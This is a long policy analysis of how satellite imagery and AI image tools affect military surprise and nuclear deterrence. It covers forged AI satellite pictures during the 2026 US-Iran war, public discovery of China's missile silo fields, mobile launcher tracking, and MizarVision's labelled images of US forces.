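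The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar, and the post had more than 950,000 views. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported on 9 March that the "after" picture was an AI-generated fake. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape and new ones had appeared. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that Google's SynthID tool found a hidden watermark that Google's AI products put into the images they make.

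Yet genuine satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the base in Bahrain. A reader who saw only the fake would have been wrong about the location and wrong to trust the image, but roughly right that an American base in the Gulf had been badly hit. Someone who learned the image was forged might have wrongly concluded that nothing had happened.

An account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, which doesn't post there, to publish a forged black-and-white view of a burning refinery in Qatar. DW noticed that all the plumes of smoke were at nearly the same stage, a sign that someone had cloned them. In April, social media users shared a supposed picture of a destroyed US base in Kuwait. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* also exposed this image through a SynthID watermark.

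One forgery showed fighter jets painted on the ground at an Iranian base, with a crater where an American bomb had supposedly hit one of the paintings. Islam, who investigated it for the fact-checking group Dismislab, counted more than 224,000 reactions to a single post. If military planners had believed the caption's claim that more than a hundred airbases had such decoys, they might have started to doubt genuine pictures of aircraft.

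Symeon Papadopoulos, an AI researcher in Greece, told DW that most people have so little experience of satellite images that probably nobody would notice a change to a small detail. Detection software helps but is unreliable. The tool ImageWhisperer identified one forgery with only 73% confidence, although the picture had Google's Gemini logo in the corner. DW warned that such tools are also known to flag real pictures as AI-made. PolitiFact describes an X account that made the same mistake, dismissing an authentic New York Times picture of crowds in Tehran as AI-generated.

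These cases can't show how often forgeries succeed, because fact-checkers can list only the ones somebody caught. Several of these forgeries had a logo or watermark that a more careful forger would avoid. Someone who erased six bombers from a real picture with ordinary editing software would leave no AI watermark.

A government with its own satellites can photograph the airfield again, but a poorer one may have to wait for the next commercial image, and its rival will know that it is waiting. Forgery also lets governments dismiss true warnings. An official whose army is loading bombs can call a real picture of it fake, and people may believe the official after a few weeks of war in which many pictures were fake.

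### From counting aircraft to predicting an attack

The tests support trusting software to count and label large equipment in clear images, especially if a person checks the surprising results. They don't cover predicting whether or when that equipment will be used.

Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, argues that machine learning can already combine satellite images, ship tracks and social media posts into "forward-looking inference of operational intentions". His main example is a report from April 2026 that Chinese groups were following American operations in Iran in this way. He lists signs that such systems use, including fuel movements and clusters of aircraft, but gives no forecasts that readers could check against events.

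Sornette wants to diagnose when a region has become so tense that a small shock could set off a war. He considers the exact date of a crisis the wrong thing to predict. A diplomat could use such a diagnosis to decide where to go next, but an air force couldn't use it to decide whether to disperse its bombers on a given night.

A fair test would need forecasts that were published in advance and scored afterwards. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none) and averages the results, so lower is better. Suppose an attack comes on the last of 50 days. A website that gave a 90% chance of attack every day would score 0.79. One that always gave 2% would score 0.020, and one that gave 2% at first and 20% on the last five days would score 0.016. Only the last website raised its forecast shortly before the attack, and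 its advantage is so small that a single attack couldn't distinguish skill from luck. It would have to do better over many crises, including those in which aircraft gathered and then left without attacking.

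## Nuclear forces: public discoveries and tracking calculations

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. If an attacker could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons, the state's threat to retaliate would no longer deter the attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), a summary of their journal article, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways to protect nuclear weapons: hardening (putting them in silos and bunkers), concealment (moving and hiding them) and redundancy (having more than an enemy could destroy).

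Exposure matters so much for nuclear forces because an attacker has to find nearly every weapon. Suppose a country has 20 missile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one. If that chance is 50%, ten launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in a million. At 90%, the chance that none survives is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. Those last nine percentage points would turn an attack that would probably fail into one that would probably succeed. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a disguise that works for one launcher would probably work for the rest.

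A government that fears such a strike can send its launchers out of their garrisons, put its forces on higher alert, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. In an extreme case, it might fire first to use weapons it expects to lose. Dispersal is the most cautious of these steps, but Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that a rival that sees launchers preparing to leave may think it has a last chance to destroy them together.

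Nuclear war would be so destructive that Fearon's condition for a peaceful deal should normally be easy to meet. But a government that believed it could disarm its rival might expect to escape most of the destruction.

### The silo fields of 2021

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in northwestern China. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains that the builders' shelters revealed the silos. Analysts had already seen similar shelters at a missile training area near Jilantai, where parts of a silo lay in the open beside them. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* had described the newer shelters there as climate tents or inflated bubbles.

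The shelters at Yumen stood about three kilometres apart across 700 square miles. A single high-resolution satellite image covers only about 30 square miles, so the researchers relied on Planet's almost daily images of the whole area, which had a resolution of three metres.

Construction had begun in March 2020, about 15 months before the public learned of it. Images of the work existed for most of that time, but outsiders hadn't recognised what they showed. Lewis and Eveleth at first dated the start of construction to after February 2021 because they had overlooked earlier work in older images. Software that examined every new image could have cut the 15-month delay far more than another satellite would have.

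According to the New York Times article *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists then searched the deserts of Xinjiang for the same signs and found about 110 more silos near Hami. A US Air Force institute reported a third field in August. Lee had spotted it in images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites that are free for anyone to download, according to *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*.

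The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* mentions a site with a pattern like that of the silo fields, but much more closely spaced, which sharper images showed to be a wind farm. By late 2021, builders had removed more than 40 shelters from the suspected silo sites. The structures underneath looked like silos, but the researchers still called them "suspected". A detector trained on the shelters could now search all of China for others, though it would probably also flag some wind turbines.

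The US government had expected something like this. Since 2018 it had noted in its annual reports on the Chinese military that China seemed to be considering silos for its newest long-range missile, the DF-41. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would at least double its stockpile of warheads within a decade. According to the New York Times, American spy satellites had probably seen the construction months before Korda did. Good Authority suggests that, besides protecting its sources, Washington may have kept quiet to avoid pressure at home for a more confrontational policy.

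American commanders therefore probably learned little from the discoveries, but politicians could now argue about them in public. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) records the reactions. Secretary of State Antony Blinken expressed concern about the rapid growth of China's arsenal, and Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, called it a "strategic breakout". Republicans in Congress said it showed that the United States had to modernise its own weapons faster. The State Department urged China to discuss ways to reduce the risk of an arms race. China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the situation at Hami.

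Lewis leaned towards the less alarming explanation that China might be building more silos than missiles and planning to move the missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to hit every silo. Eveleth was neutral. The United States had considered such a "shell game" in the 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. A government using this strategy would want its rival to see the silos, so Beijing may not have minded the publicity.

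Later evidence weakens this explanation without ruling it out. According to TWZ's *A Guide to China's Growing Long-Range Nuclear Missile Arsenal*, the State Department has said that US intelligence expects a missile in every silo. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that the Pentagon's latest count puts missiles in about 100 of the silos in the new fields. Together, the fields and 30 new silos elsewhere add 350 launchers.

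China's build-up continued despite the publicity. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads. A Stockholm research institute's estimate for 2021 was 350. In July 2026 the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported that China had acknowledged expanding its nuclear missile sites, which it described as able to withstand an attack and support a counterattack. According to the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), China had been officially silent for five years about silos that were already visible to Western satellites.

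### How quickly a picture goes out of date

Mobile launchers are large vehicles that can carry a missile away from its base. If a satellite photographs one and a website publishes the picture a time t later, the launcher, moving at speed v, could by then be anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)². The table assumes a speed of 50 km/h and ignores roads and terrain. Its last column adds 30 minutes for an attacking missile's flight, since Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes.

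| Publication delay | Greatest distance from the photographed spot | Possible area at publication | Possible area when a missile arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 km | 0 km² | 2,000 km² |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 220 km² | 3,500 km² |
| 1 hour | 50 km | 7,900 km² | 17,700 km² |
| 6 hours | 300 km | 283,000 km² | 332,000 km² |

Doubling the delay quadruples the area the target could be in at publication. Cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes shrinks that area by a factor of 36, but shrinks the area the target could be in when a distant missile arrives by only a factor of five, because the target can keep moving during the missile's flight. It could also move while the attacker decides what to do.

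These figures are upper limits. A launcher confined to one road must be somewhere on a 100-kilometre stretch after an hour. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to be sure of hitting a launcher on a single road, but at least several dozen if the launcher could choose among several roads or drive off-road. An hour's delay doesn't protect a launcher whose crew has camped for the night, because the launcher hasn't moved. The delay has to be longer than crews usually stay in one place.

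Delaying disclosure of a silo's location can't protect it, because silos don't move. The same is true of submarine piers and the garrisons where mobile launchers spend most of peacetime. A silo's main protection used to be the inaccuracy of missiles. Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

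A delay can still hide what is happening at such a site. A Maxar image from 2021 appeared to show missile loading at Jilantai. In a shell game, where missiles are moved among silos, an image of a crane lowering a missile into a silo is useful to an attacker only until the crew moves the missile. News that a garrison is empty lasts longer and could stay true for days, even if nobody knows where the launchers went.

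China seems to be protecting its silo fields by building around them. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, found more than 80 pads in satellite images, possibly for mobile launchers and air defences. The analysts they consulted also saw what may be facilities for electronic warfare and command. An attacker can count the pads in satellite images but can't tell from the count which ones will have launchers on them during a war.

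### Can mobile missiles still hide?

Lieber and Press argue that better sensors are making nuclear forces harder to hide, just as more accurate weapons have made hardened sites easier to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster ways to process the data they collect. Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces is still very hard, and they expect the strongest states to keep their weapons safe while weaker states struggle to do so.

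In *Correspondence* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that no valid technical basis had been given for the conclusion as it applied to American submarines. Their objection does not settle what would happen to a small force of trucks.

Fetter and Sankaran show that optical satellites can see the ground during only about 30% of hours, because of darkness and cloud. Weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases show that all four would have been visible at once for less than 1% of the year. Radar works at any hour, but in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 satellites to look for mobile launchers would cost at least $33 billion. Even those could have imaged a given area only 20% to 40% of the time.

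Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but each one covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch continuously. At ICEYE's prices, a thousand would cost at most $10 billion to build, which a great power could afford.

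The searcher would then have to recognise the launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, among hundreds of thousands of real ones. Software that mislabelled one lorry in 1,000 would produce 200 false targets if there were 200,000 on the roads. According to War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue that developers also have too few pictures of real launchers to train software to tell them from commercial trucks.

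Estimates for China's actual forces are less reassuring to Beijing. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after Israel's 2025 war with Iran, applies a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. In the calculation, an American nuclear strike today would leave no Chinese silo intact, and in 2035 at most two or three silo-based missiles would survive. Few mobile launchers would survive a strike in peacetime. Even if China had a considerably larger force in the 2030s, and had it on high alert with its launchers dispersed, it might keep at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads.

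Those warheads could still devastate American cities, and CSIS warns that the United States would be unwise to try such a strike. The strike would use up warheads needed to deter Russia, and the conventional weapons that might replace them may lack the range or have already been used. The results also depend on assumed chances of detection, which nobody outside the two militaries can check. But the gap between peacetime and high alert shows why China would want to disperse early in a crisis, when dispersal could most alarm Washington.

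### Geist's case for deception

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that AI will help those who hide more than those who search. In a review of the book, Lin (2025) sets out two reasons why more sensors won't make everything visible. First, some of the data will be wrong or planted, and a commander needs a theory of what to ignore, which the data can't supply. Second, combining more data takes more computation, and in the worst cases the demand grows faster than anyone can add computers. The answer could then arrive after the launchers have moved, too late to be useful.

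Lin notes that real battlefields may rarely present the worst case, and that approximate answers can take far less time to compute. Many military uses of AI therefore remain practical, but this helps less in planning a disarming strike. Software that finds 18 of 20 launchers performs very well by most standards, but the two it misses could still fire nuclear missiles.

The defender also knows its own vehicles and can secretly test decoys against its own detection software, whereas the attacker may first see the best tricks during the war. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes the "fog-of-war machines" that Geist envisages, which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

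Hiding nuclear weapons also creates risks. The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs* cites journalists' reports that Pakistan moves nuclear weapons in ordinary, unarmoured vehicles on normal roads to escape detection. Weapons moved this way would be harder for satellites to find but easier to steal. A government that has put many decoy launchers on its roads will also struggle to prove during a crisis that its real ones are at their bases.

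Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the balance could shift by the mid-2030s if one country gets far ahead in AI. Much of the cost of satellites and missiles comes from design, testing and paperwork, which AI could automate. If only one side's costs fell tenfold, that side could build dense radar constellations and missile defences faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

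Pimpale's argument is strongest for launchers that a rival can already recognise and weaker for submarines. He expects radar satellites to help find submarines from their wakes, but Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, would leave no detectable surface waves. He would also use lasers and underwater drones to find them, but these still need considerable development. He assumes that the lagging country can't keep up, although it could use false transmitters or disguised lorries, which don't require much AI.

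The disagreement is therefore partly about harm ten years from now, which nobody can measure yet. Governments' fears could do harm sooner. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also predicted arms races, because adding missiles is one way to offset better tracking. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) concludes that states confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

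The United States has the same problem with its own mobile missiles. Wermeling (2026) argues in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* that American Army and Marine launchers facing China may need to counter Chinese surveillance to survive. If that includes attacking satellites, it could add a nuclear danger, because some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

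### Secret tracking and published pictures

Governments do most of this tracking in secret. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes an American effort to use AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. In 2025 Israel used years of secret intelligence, and drones smuggled into Iran, to attack Iranian missile launchers. It claimed to have destroyed 120 of them, a third of the force. The attack was a great success against conventional missiles, but it would have been a catastrophe if the remaining 240 launchers had carried nuclear ones.

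Independent analysts see much less. Jeffrey Lewis, who helped analyse the Yumen silos, says in Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors* that his team never sees a nuclear weapon or missile and is lucky to see a vehicle carrying one. The team studies buildings and changes in routine instead. A website that could track launchers hour by hour would be new.

A rival that secretly tracks a launcher, or learns its location from a spy, is tempted to strike before the owner finds out. If a picture of the launcher is published, the owner can see it too and knows to move the launcher. A rival that already has better satellites, as the United States does, learns little from the picture, while the owner gains a useful warning. A rival without good satellites gains a possible target, especially if the rival is close enough for its missiles to arrive within minutes.

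The warning can also frighten the owner. A general staff with 40 launchers in the field might think its enemy can locate four of them. If hobbyists then post the positions of eight on a website, the staff can move those eight, but it has to consider that the enemy may have found 30. In peacetime, publication helps the exposed state because the staff has months to improve its disguises and change its routes. In a crisis it adds danger, because the staff has only hours to adapt and the same news is a reason to raise the alert level or to fire before it loses the other launchers.

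The 2021 discoveries came years before the silo fields would be fully operational, so China had time to adapt. The discoveries are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a website exposed launchers during a confrontation over Taiwan.

A government's response would then depend largely on what other evidence it could check. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), the United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, but requires both satellites and ground radars to detect the attack first. A warning from a website can't meet that requirement, though it could still influence a decision to raise the alert level. Outsiders don't know whether Russia also requires radar confirmation. China has just three early-warning satellites by CSIS's count, so it has less data to check an alarming picture against.

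## AI-labelled images of US forces before and during the 2026 Iran war

In February 2026, MizarVision began publishing the positions of American conventional forces almost daily, though nobody has yet published those of nuclear launchers hour by hour. It posted labelled pictures of fighters, tankers, air defences and warships around Iran for eight days before the war, and it kept posting after the bombing began. Both Iran and the United States could see every post.

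### The company and its labels

MizarVision was founded in 2021 and is based in Hangzhou. It has fewer than 200 employees, according to NDTV, and mainly analyses images and signals that others collect. *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026), published by Australia's ABC, puts the Chinese government's stake in the company at 5.5%. Bethany Allen, an analyst in Australia, told the ABC that this is small by Chinese standards, because state money reaches many companies through investment funds. The company isn't part of the armed forces, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it holds the certificate Chinese firms need to supply them.

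The firm gives its pictures away, which Michael Dahm, a specialist in Chinese aerospace, found suspicious. He told Zwartz and Calderwood that if the giveaway continued, somebody was probably paying for it, and that Beijing might want to shape how people saw the conflict and hinder American deployments. But free pictures are also good advertising, and these brought the small firm worldwide attention. China's foreign ministry called such releases routine market practice.

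MizarVision's software marks aircraft by type and picks out air defence systems and ships. At Ovda it labelled seven F-22s on the tarmac and four on the runway. The company adds radio signals to the images. It used them to follow a US Navy patrol plane from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier Abraham Lincoln was thought to be. Bombers rarely broadcast their positions on combat flights, but the tankers that refuel them often do. *How a Chinese company said it used AI to track US bomber* (Wang) describes a wartime report in which MizarVision tried to match tanker tracks with bomber movements and with strikes on Iran. It was unclear what AI had contributed to that analysis.

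Outsiders can't easily check the labels. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, could not verify MizarVision's claims. Two counts from Prince Sultan Air Base can be roughly compared: MizarVision counted seven E-3 radar planes, and the analyst Reuters consulted had counted six airborne radar planes on 21 February. The counts may come from different days, so the difference isn't necessarily an error.

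MizarVision doesn't disclose the sources of its images, which are disputed. Some resemble images from two Western satellite companies, Vantor and Airbus. Vantor told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Airbus rejected similar allegations from an American congressman. Chinese state media had earlier reported that MizarVision used Planet's images, but Planet said that MizarVision was not a client and that a check of its wartime posts had found no Planet images. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks MizarVision buys many images from the operator of China's more than 150 Jilin satellites.

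On 13 March MizarVision boasted that Chinese satellites had photographed F-22s at an Israeli base for the first time. By contrast, Newsgd's *Does a Chinese company disclose U.S. military information?*, a rebuttal from a Chinese state-linked outlet, said that the pictures appeared to be American and European and that Western accounts had already spread the originals. Both accounts could be true of different pictures. If the originals were already circulating, MizarVision added only the labels, and an Iranian officer could have managed without the company. If Chinese satellites took new pictures for MizarVision, it published views of the bases that nobody else had.

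### From the first batch to the fighting

MizarVision posted pictures of Prince Sultan Air Base at least half a dozen times in the week before the war. The research company Kharon dates the picture of the F-22s at Ovda to 26 February, a day earlier than NDTV does. On either date, the fighters' position was public before they flew.

| Date in 2026 | What MizarVision published | What happened |
|---|---|---|
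| 2 February | An Iranian drone carrier, without its location | |
| 20 February | First large batch: aircraft moving to Ovda, fighters in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, ships in the Arabian Sea | |
| 24 February | Patriot air defences at Prince Sultan | |
| 26–27 February | F-22s at Ovda, dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan | |
| 28 February | | The US and Israel attack; an Iranian drone hits the US naval base in Bahrain |
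| By 1 March | Bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates | Iran strikes Prince Sultan and fatally wounds an American |
| 13–14 March | | Reports of five damaged tankers at Prince Sultan |
| 19 March | The carrier Gerald R. Ford and its escorts in the Red Sea | |
| 27 March | | Iran hits an E-3 radar plane at Prince Sultan |

In March, between these dates, the company also published maps of American bomber flights from a British air base and maps that it said showed where US military aircraft were in Saudi Arabia.

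### What publication changed before the war

CIA intelligence on the whereabouts of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, led to the best-documented change to the American and Israeli timetable, and satellite pictures played no part in it. The two governments had planned to attack at night. Then the CIA, which had followed Khamenei for months, learned that he would be at a government compound in Tehran on the morning of Saturday 28 February, when senior officials were due to meet there. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026) reports that the governments moved the attack to take advantage of this. Israeli jets took off at about six in the morning, and their missiles hit the compound at about 9.40 Tehran time, killing Khamenei.

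An Israeli source quoted by ABC17 News said that Khamenei felt less vulnerable in daylight. *Missing Intelligence*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, says the CIA's information was decisive in the choice to strike immediately.

Axelrod's model of saving a surprise for high stakes fits this case well. During the war of June 2025, President Trump said publicly that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding and could have killed him. A former US official said this knowledge came from the same network that located Khamenei in 2026. So Washington had held back once and kept its source, even after Trump's public hint.

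On 27 February, someone who followed MizarVision's posts could have known roughly how many fighters were at Ovda, but satellite images could not have shown that the war would start the next morning or that Khamenei would be a target.

The posts gave Washington and Israel little reason to attack sooner for fear of losing surprise. The build-up had been public for days, and no satellite company could have exposed the two things that were still secret, the hour of the attack and the meeting.

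Iran was preparing for war, though an Israeli defence official wrote that Israel achieved "tactical surprise" despite those preparations. Iran would have prepared without MizarVision, because the United States and Israel were openly signalling that they might attack, Reuters was publishing its own aircraft counts, and Iran had satellites. The preparations were also incomplete. Iran kept its long-range missiles in mountain tunnels, but NPR's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war* (2026) describes burning vessels at the Konarak naval base and an American strike on a warship in port. If the posts did warn Iran, some of its ships still stayed in port and its leaders still gathered.

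Iran did not fire first, though the pictures might also have tempted it to do so while the aircraft stood in the open. On 1 March, American officials told congressional staff that no intelligence suggested Iran had planned to attack US forces first (Stewart and Pamuk, 2026, *Pentagon tells Congress no sign that Iran was going to attack US*). The day before, officials had told reporters that signs of a possible Iranian strike were part of the reason for the war.

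Iran's restraint does not show that published pictures are harmless, because Iran had other reasons not to strike. Destroying 11 fighters at Ovda would have left the carriers and the bombers in Missouri untouched, and would have made the war certain. A state that could destroy most of its rival's air force on the ground would have more reason to attack.

American officials also made a preemptive argument. The Arms Control Association records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested Iran was planning preemptive strikes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington knew that Israel would act and that Iran would then attack American forces, so the United States should go first. The association notes that this Iranian attack would have been a response to Israel's. Published pictures could matter to reasoning like Rubio's if they help Iran aim, because more accurate retaliation makes waiting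 more dangerous. But his quoted remarks are about Iran's intentions and don't mention pictures.

There is even less evidence of how the images affected diplomacy. They made it harder for Saudi Arabia to reassure Iran that nobody would attack from Saudi territory. Dahm suggested that Beijing might have wanted to slow the deployment. If so, it failed. The posts could even have helped Washington, because a government making an open threat benefits when outsiders confirm that its forces have arrived, as Russia did before it invaded Ukraine.

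### Jing'an and the stealth bombers

A second Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, made a bolder claim on 2 March. It said that its Jingqi system had intercepted radio conversations from American B-2 stealth bombers after they struck Iranian missile sites, and had reconstructed one bomber's flight home. Chinese state media spread the story. The post then disappeared, and Jing'an published an edited version without the interception claim, explaining that it wanted "to lower attention".

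Kharon found that aviation enthusiasts had posted the same audio clip on X a day before Jing'an did. B-2 crews use the radio during takeoff and landing, and their callsigns are not secret. Joseph Wen, who studies the Chinese military from Taiwan, thought Jing'an had probably estimated the route from earlier operations, such as the American raid on Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. The bombers had already dropped their bombs, so even a genuine interception published on 2 March would have come too late to warn Iran.

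Jing'an also says that over a few days around the start of February it tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft, and recorded over 100,000 military movements. The last figure may be less impressive than it sounds. If the company counted every position report as a movement, 100 ships reporting every ten minutes would produce 100,800 movements in a week.

The company had reasons to exaggerate. It lists the Chinese military and the state arms manufacturer Norinco among its clients, and it competes with other start-ups for government money. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Kharon that such claims may reveal more about these companies' urgent desire to seem relevant than about their abilities. Exaggeration could still do harm in a crisis, because a government that believed its suppliers could track stealth bombers might leave its aircraft in the open, expecting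 a warning that the suppliers could not provide.

### The Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment

Using satellite images, The Washington Post (2026) counted at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment that Iran's retaliation had damaged or destroyed at US military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. Strikes on those sites killed seven service members. *Radar bases housing key US missile interceptor hit in Jordan, Saudi Arabia* (Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that within days Iran hit the radar of an American missile defence battery in Jordan, along with buildings that housed similar radars in the United Arab Emirates.

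On 5 April Zwartz and Calderwood reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed MizarVision's images were helping Iran choose targets. A source in the agency said that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs the missile force, was monitoring the posts. The source said the images "would have aided their asset-based prioritisation", meaning the order in which Iran struck targets, and that Iran had hit the specific equipment the company had labelled as well as the bases. A second US government source, based in Australia, confirmed the classified assessment.

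The DIA can draw on intercepted communications and other secret information, so its view deserves weight. But "would have aided" is a judgment that the images were useful, not a report that Iran used one to aim a missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer found American officials and experts divided over whether such products posed a real threat, and NDTV reported no confirmed evidence that Iran had used them to guide its attacks.

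The State Department, another part of the US government, described MizarVision's role more narrowly. Its May *Fact Sheet* on sanctions said that the company "published open-source images", while another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, "provided satellite imagery to Iran". VOA reports that Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin satellites, collected pictures of American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests.

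The overlap between the sites MizarVision labelled and the sites Iran struck is weaker evidence than it seems that Iran used the posts, because the company labelled so many sites. If 25 American sites were within range, MizarVision had posted 20 of them, and Iran struck 20 without looking at the posts, then on average 16 of the struck sites would have appeared in posts, and at least 15 always would have. The types of equipment labelled and struck would also tend to match, since both a company seeking attention and an enemy choosing targets will pick valuable equipment such as radars and tankers.

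The posts could have helped Iran most in the first days of the war, when the labels were recent and some equipment had probably not moved since the satellites passed. Iran struck Prince Sultan Air Base less than 48 hours after the post of 27 February. That post was two weeks old when Iran struck the tankers and four weeks old when it struck the E-3, so Iran would have needed newer information for those strikes. MizarVision's March maps of aircraft in Saudi Arabia might have provided it, but Iran had better sources.

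### Iran's other sources

The IRGC had its own Chinese-built satellite. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a Financial Times investigation based on leaked Iranian documents, says that the IRGC agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of TEE-01B, which The Earth Eye had built and launched. Its images show details of about half a metre, enough to identify aircraft, compared with about five metres for Iran's best earlier military satellite. The deal also gave the IRGC access to a Chinese company's ground stations abroad, which Israel could not bomb as it had those in Iran.

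Time-stamped coordinates in the documents show that the satellite TEE-01B photographed Prince Sultan on 13, 14 and 15 March. Trump confirmed on 14 March that Iran had hit American planes there. Kasapoglu's *The War Above the War* dates the strike on the tankers to 13 March, so some of the pictures were probably taken to check the damage. Beijing dismissed the story as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. A later CNN investigation, summarised by Ynet, attributed Iran's precision largely to the satellite.

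Iran also had Khayyam, a satellite that Russia built and launched for it in 2022. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* gives the satellite's resolution as 0.7 metres and says it is highly likely that Iran used its images against American bases.

Russia reportedly gave more direct help. In the first week of the war, three officials told The Washington Post that Moscow was giving Iran the locations of American warships and aircraft (*Russia is providing Iran intelligence to target U.S. forces, officials say*, 2026). The bombing had already reduced Iran's own ability to find them. Two of the officials said China did not appear to be aiding Iran's defence, although they may not have counted a satellite Iran had bought in 2024.

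A Ukrainian intelligence assessment seen by Reuters listed at least 24 Russian satellite surveys of 46 sites in the region between 21 and 31 March, and said that Iran attacked military bases and headquarters within days of a survey. It said one survey covered Prince Sultan shortly before the strike of 27 March, and another satellite passed over the next day to see the result. Reuters couldn't confirm the assessment, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in exposing Russian help to Iran. But a Western military source and a regional security source also said that Russia had shared images.

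The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* summarises a September CNN report that cited two US officials and said Russian satellites had played a "vital role" in that strike. CNN's tracking data showed them passing over targets just before attacks. The tracks are weak evidence on their own because satellites pass over the Gulf all the time, so a Russian one would have preceded almost any strike. A better test would compare satellite passes on the days before strikes with those on ordinary days.

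Iran could identify buildings on American bases without satellites. Vandermeersch found that Google Maps named the headquarters and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which Iran destroyed, and that users' reviews indicated when the gym was busiest. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, says Iran also has agents who watch American bases.

| Source | What it offered Iran | Best evidence that Iran used it |
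|---|---|---|
| MizarVision's posts | Labelled aircraft, ships and air defences | The DIA's assessment, known through anonymous sources |
| TEE-01B | Half-metre images of places Iran chose | Leaked Iranian documents with times and coordinates |
| Russia | Positions of ships and aircraft, images before and after strikes | Several governments' officials, satellite tracks |
| Online maps | Names and uses of fixed buildings | Iran destroyed some of the named buildings |

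The evidence is strongest for TEE-01B, because it comes from Iran's own records. Public posts could still have helped, since labelled images would save time for an Iranian officer with too many pictures and too few analysts, particularly after a week of bombing that could not reach MizarVision. Kasapoglu argues that Iran's strikes became more selective as it fired fewer missiles, which suggests outside help with imagery and AI. But a force running short of missiles would choose its targets more carefully even without such help.

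### Who was exposed

MizarVision's posts were public but mostly covered one side. The company geolocated American aircraft and showed Israeli air defences, but its February picture of an Iranian drone carrier left out the location. Western companies' images provided some of the missing coverage of Iran. Within a day of the first strikes, NPR used them to show damage to Iran's ships, hangars and missile tunnels.

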